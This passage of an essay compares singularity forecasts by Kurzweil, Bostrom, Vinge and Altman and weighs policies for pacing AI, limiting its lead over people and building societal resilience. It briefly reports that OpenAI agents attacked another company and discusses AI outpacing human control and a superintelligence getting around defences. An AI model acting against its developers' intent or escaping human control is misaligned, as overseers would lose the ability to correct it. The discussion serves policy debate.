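The weakest step in Bostrom's method is inferring what the machine values from what its creators want. In 1998, Bostrom treated unintended values as the result of a serious mistake. He joked that a superintelligence could devote itself to making park benches, but found it hard to see why anyone would build one that did. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he argued at length that such mistakes would be easy to make. OpenAI did not want its agents to attack another company. Bostrom's method can therefore show what would follow if developers succeed in giving a machine the values they intend, but not whether they will.

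Kurzweil predicts quantities, such as how much computing a dollar will buy. His curves do not show what anyone will use the computing for, which may be one reason his forecasts of particular products did so badly. Altman made a similar distinction in the December interview, saying that the order of future inventions would probably be very unpredictable, but that "the trend seems certain at this point".

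Kurzweil and Bostrom make different kinds of prediction, and people deciding what to do about AI would need both. If Kurzweil is right, people can estimate how powerful the machines of 2045 will be without knowing their purposes. They can also work out what a machine's purposes will lead it to do, if Bostrom is right, even when they don't know when it will arrive.

### Altman's changing dates

Within eighteen months, Altman placed the singularity in the recent past, the present and the near future. Some of his statements also combine the two conceptions.

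In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote in June 2025 that humanity was "past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". The metaphor implies that what lies ahead can't be seen, but he went on to describe it. He wrote that AI agents capable of real cognitive work had arrived in 2025, systems that could produce novel insights would probably follow in 2026, and robots that could do tasks in the real world might come in 2027. People would still love their families and swim in lakes. They would be amazed by each new ability, then get used to it and expect more, and "we'll all get better stuff".

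Most of Altman's forecast fits the technology-series view, but he attributes the new technologies to greater intelligence. He called OpenAI a superintelligence research company and described researchers' use of existing AI tools to build better ones as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also imagined people making the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way. The robots would then run the mines, lorries and factories needed to make more.

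He described all this as "one smooth curve" that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. But a smooth curve need not be gentle. In Sandberg's equation, growth with φ above 1 is smooth until the date when it becomes infinite. Whether people could manage the change depends on how steep the curve gets and whether they are still in charge.

Altman's forecast for 2026 has held up well, since AI has proved theorems that no person could. In *Our principles*, from April of that year, Altman (2026) still presented AI as a technology "like others before", though he expected it to let people do far more than steam engines or electricity did.

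By July Altman was telling a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Altman recalled discussing superintelligence over lunch a decade earlier without expecting to see it. But in the December interview, he said that people in San Francisco were right that "we are on the eve of the singularity" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*).

| Date | What he said or wrote | Conception |
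|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | The takeoff has started, and wonders will become routine | Mostly technology series, with greater intelligence as the cause |
| April 2026 | AI is a technology like earlier ones but far more powerful | Technology series |
| July 2026 | The singularity is happening now | Probably intelligence transition, because he was discussing superintelligence |
| December 2026 | The singularity is about to happen, and AI must not get too far ahead of people | Both |

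The first and last dates can be consistent, because someone who falls into a black hole crosses the event horizon before reaching the singularity. Humanity could likewise have passed the horizon by 2025 and still be on the eve of the singularity in 2026. But Altman's statement in July that people were already in the singularity does not fit this sequence.

The dates are consistent only if "singularity" changed its meaning, from a period of accelerating change that had already begun (July) to a future point when AI goes beyond what people can understand (December). Altman did not make this distinction. In 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), an edited Chinese translation of the December interview, he even describes how strange time has felt while living through the singularity so far. He seems to use the word loosely in conversation, so a change in his dates is poor evidence that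 anything happened to AI between July and December.

His reasons are more informative. In December he said that coming models, given a lot of computing power and some way to learn from results, would invent things that had been impossible before. His examples included video games, computer chips, space elevators and nanobots, and he also expected an end to the common cold. This is close to the popular list of products, and he could have used it to argue for going faster.

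Altman called for limits on how much more intelligent than people AI may become, so that people can still follow what is happening and forecast the future well. He added that what people fail to understand may also be harder to control. In effect, he treats the unpredictability thesis as a danger to avoid rather than a fact about the future. Such a limit makes sense only if the greater intelligence is what matters and has not yet arrived. If human engineers were going to design the nanobots, there would be no reason to limit the intelligence of AI.

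Altman did not think the limit had to be permanent. According to 凤凰网, he expected people to become more intelligent too, through better explanations from machines, advances in biology, or direct links between brains and computers. Vinge saw this kind of intelligence amplification as a route to the singularity, but Altman wanted it to let people keep up.

### What to do

If invention is speeding up while people stay in charge, the sensible response is to adapt, which doesn't require slowing AI down. Kurzweil told Science Friday that his main concern was how quickly people would have to change jobs and expectations. He favoured some further guidelines for AI but thought that legal liability already gave companies a strong reason to avoid harm. He also gave people a reason to look after their health. By his estimate, medical progress adds about four months to life expectancy each year, and between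 2029 and 2035 it will start to add a full year.

Someone who expects an intelligence transition has more reason to act early, because people may not be able to correct a mistake once a greater intelligence is in charge. Even so, Vinge thought no law could prevent the transition, because automation brings such large economic, military and even artistic advantages that a ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He compared the singularity to an avalanche. People could not stop it, but they would set it off and might be able to choose a less harmful way to do so.

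Fisher and Severini point out that this belief adds to the pressure it describes. If enough companies and governments think a transformation is inevitable and whoever gets there first will have a great advantage, each has a reason to race. Yet people have held back from some technologies. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and nobody is known to have cloned a person since. This is only weak evidence that governments could restrain AI, because cloning people would bring a country little wealth or military power.

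Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, rejects the idea that the outcome is fixed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, criticises people who treat building AI like "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice", because he thinks the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had called for slower improvement in AI so that work on preventing harm could keep up, adding that "Progress will still seem fast". His November essay outlines legislation for the companies that build the most advanced models:

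- They would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- The government could block training that it judged too risky.

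The waiting period would work like the six months of chip-making that stop the speed explosion from becoming infinite. However fast the machines thought, a company could go through at most about four to six such generations a year. But the waiting period would not limit the size of each improvement, and companies could try to avoid the wait by making many improvements that each fall just short of "much stronger".

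Amodei opposes a general pause, but his company has taken smaller steps. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. One company alone can evidently do little to slow overall progress, which gives Amodei a reason to want legislation.

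Altman's proposal would limit how far AI gets ahead of people rather than how fast it improves. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which he wrote with the company's president, Greg Brockman, presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". The limits would change over time, and companies would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each new threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the statement with the same title, calls this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

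Downes has a point, since a limit that can rise needs a rule for when it may rise. It also needs a scale that can measure both people and machines. OpenAI refers to perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next words. Perplexity is useful for comparing models, but in 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in experiments that people were already worse at predicting the next word than quite small language models. If the limit were human-level perplexity, AI would have passed it years ago, well before it could do research.

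Other critics accept the aim but distrust the people proposing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. He does not think the AI industry should regulate itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Landymore finds it comical that the head of one of the world's biggest AI companies worries that AI is progressing too fast, as if nobody could do anything about it.

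People who see AI as a normal technology prioritize resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay that email filters and web browsers are better places for defences against fraud, because a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. They also warned that drastic measures to control superintelligence could make things worse if AI is a normal technology, because restricting it to a few companies would concentrate power and leave society with fewer defenders. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan now call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

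| Policy | What it assumes | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt to new technologies | People stay in charge | AI stops being a tool |
| Limit the speed of AI development | Time lets safety work catch up | Rivals do not slow down, or each step is too large |
| Limit AI's lead over people | Someone can measure the lead | The measure misses the abilities that matter |
| Strengthen society's defences | Defenders can keep up with attackers | A greater intelligence finds ways around every defence |

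People can combine these policies, as a recent case in cryptography shows. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had used unreleased models to find weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. They told the American government first and kept their methods secret, which gave other people time to prepare. People need such time to build defences, and it helps only if they use it to do so. Both companies also moved up their own switch to newer standards, to the first half of 2027, which is a form of resilience.

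The policies conflict more when a government has to choose who may use the strongest models. People who fear a new leading intelligence want as few of these models as possible until developers can control them. Those who regard AI as a normal technology want banks, hospitals and software companies to get the models early, to find their own weaknesses before attackers do.

### Whether the description changes attitudes

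Most people cannot judge technical claims about AI for themselves. Fisher and Severini cite research showing that people rely instead on metaphors and cues from prominent figures. A description of the singularity could therefore affect which policies people support, even if it gave them no new facts about AI.

Experiments have found that descriptions of AI affect how people judge it. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Pranav Khadpe and colleagues asked 260 people to use a chatbot that a person was secretly operating. They described the chatbot to each user with one of several metaphors, such as a toddler or an experienced professional. Users who expected less competence rated the chatbot more highly afterwards, although the operators did not know which description each user had read. But in another study, people were keener to try a system that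 sounded competent. Impressive descriptions may therefore attract people to AI and then leave them disappointed.

The term used for an automated decision-making system can also affect how complex people think it is and how much they trust it. Markus Langer and colleagues (2022) found this in two experiments, with 397 and 622 people, reported in *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"*. Their result is a reason to expect that calling all AI "Super Intelligence" will affect public opinion, though it does not show in which direction.

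No published experiment appears to compare the two conceptions of the singularity. An experiment could do so by randomly assigning adults to read one of two short texts with the same date and the same facts about current AI. One text would predict that machines will become more capable than people and take over the design of new technology, and the other that people will use AI to invent new technologies faster and faster. Participants would then say whether they supported a waiting period for new models, a limit on AI's abilities, money for retraining workers and stronger defences against cyberattacks, and who they expected to make the most important decisions in 2050. Detecting a difference of ten percentage points in support would take about 400 people per group.

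The text about machines taking over would probably sound more frightening, and fear alone might increase support for limits. The researchers would therefore need a hopeful and a worrying version of each text, which would require four groups and about 1,600 people. If support for limits depended on the tone rather than the conception, the argument over what "singularity" means would affect public opinion less than how alarming the speaker sounds.
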